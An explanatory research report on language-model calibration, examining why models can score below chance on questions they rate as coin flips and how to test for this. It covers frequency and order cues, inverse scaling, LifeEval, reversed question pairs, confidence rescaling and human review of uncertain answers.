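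Picking the more common name works fairly well for "Which country is larger?", because large countries are mentioned more often, but it usually gives the wrong answer to "Which is smaller?" At the earliest available training checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, name frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices on eight of nine "smaller" tasks. Chan and colleagues trained their own small models, which never quite lost this preference and stayed more accurate when the right answer was the more common name.

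A finished model may rely on such cues when its knowledge is weak. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models to compare rivers, cities, mountains and other things, and separately asked for the numbers, such as each river's length. The models' choices often contradicted the numbers they gave. The researchers then checked whether three surface cues predicted those choices: which name was more popular, which came first, and which was more strongly associated with words like "longest".

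When a model followed the cues against its own numerical estimates, those estimates tended to be less accurate and to vary more from prompt to prompt, and this variation is a rough measure of doubt. The pattern was strongest in the largest models. The order of the names usually had more influence than their popularity. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model preferred. Across models, the chance of a right answer rose by 10% to 25% when the larger item was also the more popular one.

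Answers that followed the cues against the numbers were mostly wrong, partly because of how the answers were sorted. When the model's choice on a two-choice question disagrees with the ranking from its numbers, one of them must be right, and the numbers were right more often. Lehmann and colleagues didn't group answers by confidence, so their result doesn't establish that answers rated as coin flips would be right less than half the time.

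Whether fame misleads a model would depend on the subject. The more famous of two random cities is usually the larger, so a model that guesses by fame should beat chance on city size. Fame is a poor guide to atomic number, another of the ten subjects, because hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are famous but have low atomic numbers.

A famous name can also make a model confident in a wrong answer rather than unsure. Chhikara gives the example of a model asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The right answer was Michio Sugeno, but the model answered "Geoffrey Hinton", one of the best-known AI researchers, with 93% confidence.

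### Tasks on which larger models fell below chance

Popular misconceptions mislead models in a similar way, and on TruthfulQA the larger early models repeated them more often. A public contest later collected other tasks on which larger models did worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks from 99 entries.

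Several winning tasks closely resemble something familiar. Memo Trap asks for a phrase that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently. Redefine gives π the value 462 and then asks a question that depends on that value. NeQA adds "not" to ordinary quiz questions, so a model that overlooks the word answers the original question. Human checkers agreed with at least 98% of the official answers on every task, so errors in the answer keys can't explain the results.

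In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model judges whether a bet was worth taking. The prompt's worked examples contain only good bets that won and bad bets that lost, but in the final question a good bet loses or a bad one wins. A model that has learned from the examples to say "yes" after a win will be wrong. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models generally started near chance on this task and fell below it at about 10²² arithmetic operations (FLOPs) of training.

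The smallest models apparently couldn't pick up the misleading pattern, so they guessed. A somewhat larger model that leaned only slightly toward the wrong answer would be the most likely to score below one half in its coin-flip bin. As the lean grew, the errors would move into higher confidence bins, as they do in Koriat's model for strongly misleading questions. The published curves pool all answers, so they can't confirm this.

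The decline often reversed in even larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reported a recovery on six of the eleven tasks, and a single worked example in the prompt made the curve U-shaped or flat on all eleven. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gave nine of the tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which can reason at length before answering. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, a logic task, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect.

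In that study, the researchers also hid simple counting questions, such as how many fruits an apple and an orange make, among mathematical puzzles. When the prompt contained several puzzles, the Claude models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Famous paradoxes had the same effect. Remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases did almost no harm, which suggests that a distraction has to look relevant to do harm.

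### What repeated samples show

Asking the same question many times helps distinguish a true coin flip from a lean toward the wrong answer. Let x be the chance that a single answer to a two-choice question is right. The table shows the effect of taking a majority vote and how five answers tend to divide.

| x | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 25 right | 5 answers split 3–2 | 5 answers identical |
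|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 63% | 6% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 58% | 9% |
| 30% | 16% | 2% | 44% | 17% |
| 10% | 1% | under 0.1% | 8% | 59% |

Voting amplifies the model's preference, so it turns a slight lean toward the wrong answer into a nearly certain error. The table also shows that five samples are too few to identify the real coin flips, because a 3–2 split is almost as common when x is 40% as when it is 50%. With 100 samples, the standard error in estimating x is at most 5 percentage points.

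*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) samples five answers to each question from a law school admission test, partly to test whether reasoning models' errors are too consistent for voting to correct. Errors can be that consistent. In Ovcharov's test with hidden questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong in all eight attempts about three times as often as random guessing would be.

The score for low-agreement questions also depends on whether the researcher counts every sample or only the majority's answer. Suppose that between 50% and 60% of a model's samples agree on each question in a bin. If every sample counts, accuracy in the bin can't be below 40%, even if the majority is wrong on every question. If only the majority's answer counts, accuracy can be anything from 0% to 100%.

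Few studies plot a model's accuracy against how often it gives the same answer when asked again. Wei and colleagues did so for SimpleQA, but its questions had no answer options, and no one appears to have published a similar plot for two-choice questions. Such a plot would show directly whether a model is wrong more often than right on questions where its answers vary.

As in Koriat's theory of human confidence, agreement among a model's samples doesn't show that the answer is right.

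The likeness is weaker in where the agreement comes from. If a model answers directly, its samples are random draws from its token probabilities, so taking more of them only estimates those probabilities again. At a temperature of 0, the model always writes the likeliest token, so the samples should all agree even if the model was almost evenly split. A habit of picking the first option also produces agreement that isn't based on any considerations. Swapping the options reveals this habit, because a model that always picks the first option will choose each answer half the time if both orders are used equally.

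Samples with written reasoning are closer to Koriat's account, since each may bring up different facts. But when Lehmann and colleagues read some of Qwen3's reasoning, the model often seemed to have settled on an answer before it produced any numbers, and then to have used the numbers to justify it. Five such samples may agree because they start from the same guess, with little independent evidence behind any of them.

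## How can genuine miscalibration be told from a skewed set of questions?

The same model can be underconfident on one set of questions and overconfident on another. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a Claude model's mean confidence was 2.5 points below its accuracy on a standard set of tasks and about 20 points above it on a hard set. A GPT model was overconfident on both, by 11 and 37 points. All twelve models in the study had a larger gap on the hard set.

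Calibration always describes a population of questions, so neither result is the model's "true" calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, note that the definition "depends crucially on the distribution" of questions. A below-chance score on questions the model rates as coin flips therefore shows genuine miscalibration only for a specified population, and only if the test questions are a fair sample of it.

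### Which population is natural for a language model?

Gigerenzer and colleagues judged people against the surroundings where they had learned their cues. For a language model, the closest equivalent is its training text. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why a base model, one without post-training, should be calibrated on such text. Training lowers a model's loss, which is −ln(p) when the model gave probability p to the text that came next. Suppose the answers a model favors with 50% probability are right only 40% of the time. Its average loss on those questions is 0.693, and lowering the probability of its favored answers to 40% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training should make such an easy improvement.

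The improvement is small, though. A model that is right 80% of the time at 90% confidence has the same 10-point gap, but closing it would reduce the loss by 0.044, more than twice as much. Training therefore does less to correct a low coin-flip bin than an equally large error near the top of the scale.

To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Post-trained models were often overconfident, and written reasoning made both kinds less well calibrated on math problems.

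In one comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base version and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a third, which was also trained on preferences between pairs of answers. All three answered the same questions, so the choice of questions alone can't explain the difference.

A model can be calibrated on its training text as a whole but not on every part of it. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore have to assume that it is also calibrated on each test set. This is plausible if the test resembles a reasonably large part of the training text, but a quiz full of misleading questions would resemble only a tiny part.

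Someone who relies on a model's answers needs it to be well calibrated on the questions they will ask. Those questions differ between a hospital and a law firm, change over time and rarely come with an answer key. Good calibration for one group of users may not carry over to another. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a recalibrated Qwen model was right on 36% of the English questions in a bin with a mean confidence of 45%, and on 44% of the Arabic questions in the same bin. The two tests differed in their questions as well as their language.

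A database is easier to sample, because researchers can list every possible question and look up the answers. But a list of 4,000 cities has about 8 million pairs, and nobody will ask about most of them. Lehmann and colleagues used the most popular entries in Wikidata. These are closer to what people ask about, but they are not a random sample of the database.

Calibration also depends on the subject of the questions. In their data, the more popular of two cities was larger 63% of the time, but the more popular of two chemical elements had the higher atomic number only 24% of the time. An unsure model that always picked the more popular element would therefore be miscalibrated across all such element questions, even though nobody chose them to mislead it.

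### LifeEval: miscalibration without trick questions

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that generates its questions from a formula. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age they have reached, for example that an American man has lived at least 25 years. The model guesses the person's age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

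The researchers calculate the true probability from US government life tables. If the guess is g and the permitted error is r years,

true probability = sum of Sᵢqᵢ for every age i from g − r to g + r,

where Sᵢ is the chance that the person survives to age i and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. A model's score is this probability, so it doesn't depend on when any particular person happened to die. The 808 questions vary only in sex, starting age and permitted error, and the researchers did not keep or drop any because of how models answered them, apart from removing unusable responses.

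When guesses had to be within one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but only 9.6% of guesses were correct. When guesses could be off by 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and 92.0% were correct. The models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest.

Random error in reporting can't account for the gap at one year. Suppose a model's inner confidence is 9.6%, and its reports add a random error with a standard deviation of 14 points, the size Juslin and colleagues estimated for people. Reports can't go below zero, which raises their average, but only to about 12%.

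The five models sold as reasoning models did much better than the six ordinary chat models.

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Calibration error | 3.7 points | 15.0 points |
| Rise in overconfidence per 10-point rise in difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

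The two groups guessed ages about equally well, and both came close to the best possible rate of 56.8%. The chat models' overconfidence therefore came from their confidence ratings, not from worse guesses. Claude Haiku 3 was the most extreme case, with overconfidence that rose 10 points for every 10-point rise in difficulty. This means its confidence, about 80% on average, hardly changed with the permitted error.

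Some models may have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check every response for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in 22% of them. For DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best calibrated, it found strong evidence in 71% or more. But memorization can't fully explain why reasoning models did better. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, showed strong evidence in only one response, and its calibration error was just 3.7 points on the responses with no sign of memorization. The error was 8.4 points for GPT-4o, a chat model with no strong evidence in any response. Across all the models, the pattern of overconfidence on hard questions remained in the responses with no sign of memorization.

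LifeEval is good evidence of genuine miscalibration because the model doesn't lower its confidence enough even though the source of the difficulty, the requirement to be within one year, is in the question.

The size and even the direction of the average error depend on which ranges the researchers chose. With about a third of the questions at one year and two thirds at 20 years, average overconfidence would have been zero. With an even larger share at 20 years, the models would have looked underconfident. But changing the mix would not remove the errors at either range.

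LifeEval can't show whether models score below chance on questions they rate as coin flips, because guessing an age is not a two-choice question. A true rate of 9.6% is low because even the best guess is rarely right to within a year. The eleven models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

### The two-choice questions in the same study

Michael and colleagues also used five existing tests. Across all six tests, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. One of the five, BoolQ, consists of yes/no questions that people had typed into Google, so it is closer to real user questions than most tests.

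Every model beat chance on BoolQ overall, with accuracies from 69% for Llama 3.1 8B to 86% for GPT-o3. Ten of the eleven models were overconfident, by 8 to 17 points, and GPT-o3 was underconfident by 3.5 points. The study plots accuracy in the low-confidence bins but doesn't give the exact values or the size of each bin.

For some models, the bins at 50% confidence or lower must be almost empty. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean confidence was 99.35%, which is 0.65 points short of full confidence. Each answer at 50% or lower falls at least 50 points short, so at most 1.3% of its answers (32 of 2,503) can have been in that range. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 40% from guessing takes about 160 answers.

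The data cleaning may also have removed some of the most uncertain answers. Across the study, the researchers dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", and they kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form. This cut BoolQ from 3,270 questions to 2,503. Using the same questions for every model made the comparison fair, but a study of coin-flip questions would need to keep the uncertain replies and decide in advance how to score them.

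### Five tests and what each explanation predicts

A single accuracy figure can't show why a model scores below chance on questions it rates as coin flips, but five further tests can narrow down the cause. The table is for tests run on new questions, so that luck in the original set doesn't carry over. "More questions" means questions from the same writers, selected with the same filter.

| Cause of the dip | More questions | Random draw from a named population | Options swapped, answer key balanced | Question also asked in reverse | Model not used in the filter |
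|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sample | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Misleading questions | Stays | Shrinks or disappears | Stays | Stays | Probably appears too |
| Filtering for errors | Stays | Disappears | May shrink | May shrink | Usually smaller |
| Default guess | Stays | Depends on the answer key | Disappears | Disappears over both versions | Depends on that model's habits |
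| Genuine miscalibration | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | May or may not appear |

Response error has no row because it can't push the bin below one half by itself.

Testing more questions from the same source only rules out bad luck. A random draw of questions is the most important test for genuine miscalibration, because a dip caused by question writers or filters should disappear. The comparison with a second model, in the last column, isn't conclusive on its own, because both models may be misled by the same cues and a fault may be specific to one model.

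Swapping the options can move an answer to a different confidence bin. One solution is to average each option's probability over both orders and treat the option with the higher average as the model's choice. Suppose a model gives "Lima" a 99% probability when Lima comes first and 3% when it comes second. The average is 51%, so the question is a coin flip even though the model looked nearly certain in each order. Researchers who bin the answers before averaging would count it as a high-confidence question.

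### Asking the question in reverse

Asking a yes/no question in both directions distinguishes a belief from a habit of giving the same answer. A model that wrongly believes Lima is west of Miami will get both versions wrong, answering "yes" to "Is Lima west of Miami?" and "no" to "Is Miami west of Lima?" A model that says "no" by default will get one of the two right.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used 4,834 such pairs, in which the correct answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. They had fifteen leading models, and one base model for comparison, answer each question ten times, reasoning step by step. For one pair, they collected 200 responses to each question from Gemini 2.5 Flash. When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, the model correctly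 said "no" in 198 responses. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly said "no" in 126, or 63%. A test with only the second question would show the model doing worse than a coin flip on an easy fact.

The researchers flagged a pair when accuracy on its two versions differed by at least half and the errors matched the model's general lean toward "yes" or "no" on similar questions. They flagged 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, 7.4% for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For eight models with low rates, they later took 100 responses per question, and on average 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified, so roughly a quarter of the original flags for those models may have been luck. The researchers also left out obscure subjects and chose pairs with similar values, so the pairs were not a random sample.

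A lean toward "no" can also be a real opinion. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), several models seldom said "yes" when asked whether an action was wise. When asked whether it was unwise or a mistake, three Gemma models, phi-4 and Mistral-24B said "yes" 75% to 90% of the time, so they did disapprove. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly said "no" to both versions. Answers to the original question alone could not have distinguished these two groups.

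### A worked design with pairs of cities

A study could apply these tests to city populations. Before testing any model, the researchers would choose a database, a date and a minimum population, and list every city that qualifies. They would also set the range of the coin-flip bin in advance, for example 50% to 55%. Hoffrage's experiments showed how much the minimum population matters, so the researchers might repeat the study with a different minimum.

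Suppose the list has 4,000 cities and the model puts 2% of its answers in the coin-flip bin. One option is to draw some cities at random and ask about every pair, as Gigerenzer and colleagues did. The number of questions grows quickly, but the answers are not independent. A model that badly misjudges one city will make mistakes on many of its pairs. If ρ is the correlation between answers that share a city, and each answer in the bin shares a city with m others there on average,

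design effect = 1 + ρm.

When the questions cover all pairs of n cities, m is about 2(n − 2) times the share of answers in the bin. With 200 cities and 2% of answers in the bin, m is 2 × 198 × 0.02, or about 8. The table assumes ρ is 0.1.

| Questions | Number | Answers in the bin | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of 25 cities | 300 | 6 | 5 or 6 |
| All pairs of 200 cities | 19,900 | 398 | 222 |
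| Random pairs from all 4,000 cities | 19,900 | 398 | 383 |
| All pairs of 400 cities | 79,800 | 1,596 | 616 |

The 300 pairs in the 1991 experiment were enough because 80 students answered them and often gave 50% as their confidence. The same pairs would provide almost no information about a single model's accuracy in the 50% bin. Detecting a true accuracy of 40% takes about 160 independent answers in that bin, and detecting 45% takes about 620. All pairs of 200 cities would be enough to detect 40%, but drawing pairs from the whole list of cities is more efficient because few answers in the bin would then share a city.

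ρ is a guess, and a pilot study would have to estimate it. If ρ were 0.25, the 398 answers from 200 cities would be equivalent to about 134 independent ones, too few to detect 40% reliably.

The model then answers each pair in four versions, with the cities in both orders and with both "larger" and "smaller" in the question. This makes 79,600 prompts from 19,900 pairs, but the extra versions aren't independent questions. Lehmann and colleagues used twelve prompts per pair. Tests on this scale are practical, since *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) used 40,000 two-choice questions about latitude.

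The researchers could ask quiz writers to pick 2,000 surprising pairs from the same list. They could make a third set by running another model on the random pairs and keeping those it gets wrong. If the bin's accuracy is 52% on the random pairs and 41% on the writers' pairs, the writers' choices caused the dip. If it is 41% on the random pairs in both orders and with both wordings, the model is miscalibrated on this population, though it might still be calibrated on rivers or elements.

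The design works only if the model rates enough questions near 50%. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that some models almost never state 50%. With such a model, even 79,800 questions might yield only a handful of 50% ratings. Confidence measured from token probabilities may fall near 50% more often. Researchers could also take the lowest 2% of stated ratings, whatever their values, but 41% accuracy at a rating of 80% would be a different finding from 41% accuracy at a rating of 50%.

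### Rescaling the confidence

The usual repair for overconfidence, temperature scaling, can't fix a coin-flip bin that scores below chance, because it never takes confidence in the favored option below 50%. For two-choice questions, the formula in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) is

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−h/T)),

where h is the log-odds of the chosen answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), p is the model's original confidence in it and T is a constant. In the latitude study, the best value of T for Gemma 3 12B was 3.3. That turns 99% into 80% and 90% into 66%, while 50% stays at 50%.

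Strong rescaling can also fill the coin-flip bin with answers the model originally rated well above 50%. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied the method to stated confidence on medical questions and found that the best T was about 48. This compressed the model's ratings from a range of 50% to 100% into a range of 50% to 62%. A rating of 80% became 50.7%, and a rating of 99% became 52.4%. To interpret low accuracy in the coin-flip bin, readers therefore need to know whether the researchers sorted the answers before or after rescaling.

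Platt scaling is more flexible because it multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, the added constant can move the boundary between the two answers. If researchers apply Platt scaling to the log-odds of "yes", it can correct a model that answers "no" too often by changing some of its answers. Such corrections don't need much data; *RBCorr* (2026), a method for removing response biases, gave stable results with about 100 labeled questions.

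Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the measured accuracy of its bin, so 50% can become 40%. The code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) has a target of at least ten answers per bin. Ten answers are far too few to distinguish 40% accuracy from guessing, since a model that guesses on ten two-choice questions gets four or fewer right 38% of the time.

### Reversing the answers

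Once the corrected confidence is 40%, it makes sense to switch answers, but this works only if the dip recurs on new questions from the same source. Suppose the model's true accuracy in the bin is 53%, and the user reverses the answers whenever fewer than half are right in a trial of 20. The user will wrongly reverse them 31% of the time by chance, and accuracy in the bin will then fall from 53% to 47%.

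A larger trial reduces the risk of being misled by luck, but it can't correct for a skewed source of questions. A rule learned from quiz questions may work on the next quiz but fail in everyday use. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found a similar problem with ordinary recalibration. Corrections fitted on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, improved calibration on a harder version of the test, but corrections fitted on the harder version generally worsened calibration on GSM8K.

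Even a successful reversal gains little when the bin is small. If 2% of answers are in the bin and 40% of them are right, reversing them raises overall accuracy by 0.4 points. The other checks should also come before any reversal. If a default guess caused the dip, correcting that guess makes more sense than reversing every uncertain answer, including those that had a good basis.

### Sending uncertain answers to a reviewer

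Many users have a person check the answers a model is least sure of. This is more worthwhile when the model scores below chance on those answers. The imaginary model from the start of the report was right on 66 of 100 questions, including 8 of the 20 in its coin-flip bin. A reviewer who corrected every mistake in that bin would raise the total to 78. Checking 20 answers at random would raise it to about 73, and reversing every answer in the bin without checking would raise it to 70.

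Reviewing the answers is also safer when the cause of the dip is unknown. If the test was skewed and half the answers in the bin are right on the user's own questions, a reviewer still finds ten mistakes in 20 answers, while reversing them gains nothing. But the reviewer should not use the model's answer to break a tie, because if answers in the bin really are right only 40% of the time, a coin flip would be more accurate.

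A fixed cutoff can also fail because a model's confidence rarely falls below it. A rule to review every answer below 70%, for example, would catch almost nothing from a model that rarely goes below 80%. Reviewing the least confident tenth of answers avoids this problem. Temperature scaling doesn't change which answers are in that tenth, because it keeps them in the same order. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* likewise notes that any rescaling that preserves order can improve calibration without helping a user decide which answers to withhold. To help with that decision, the model has to get better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones.

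Letting the model decline to answer also changes which answers the reviewer sees. Kumaran and colleagues found that models declined mainly when their confidence was low, though Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the time. A coin-flip bin measured without this option may therefore be nearly empty once users allow "I don't know".

Regular review also gives users data that public tests lack, because the checked answers are to their own questions, which no quiz writer or filter has selected. After about 160 independent checks of answers at 50% confidence, a user would have a good chance of detecting a true accuracy of 40%, and could then decide whether to try reversing the answers in the next batch.
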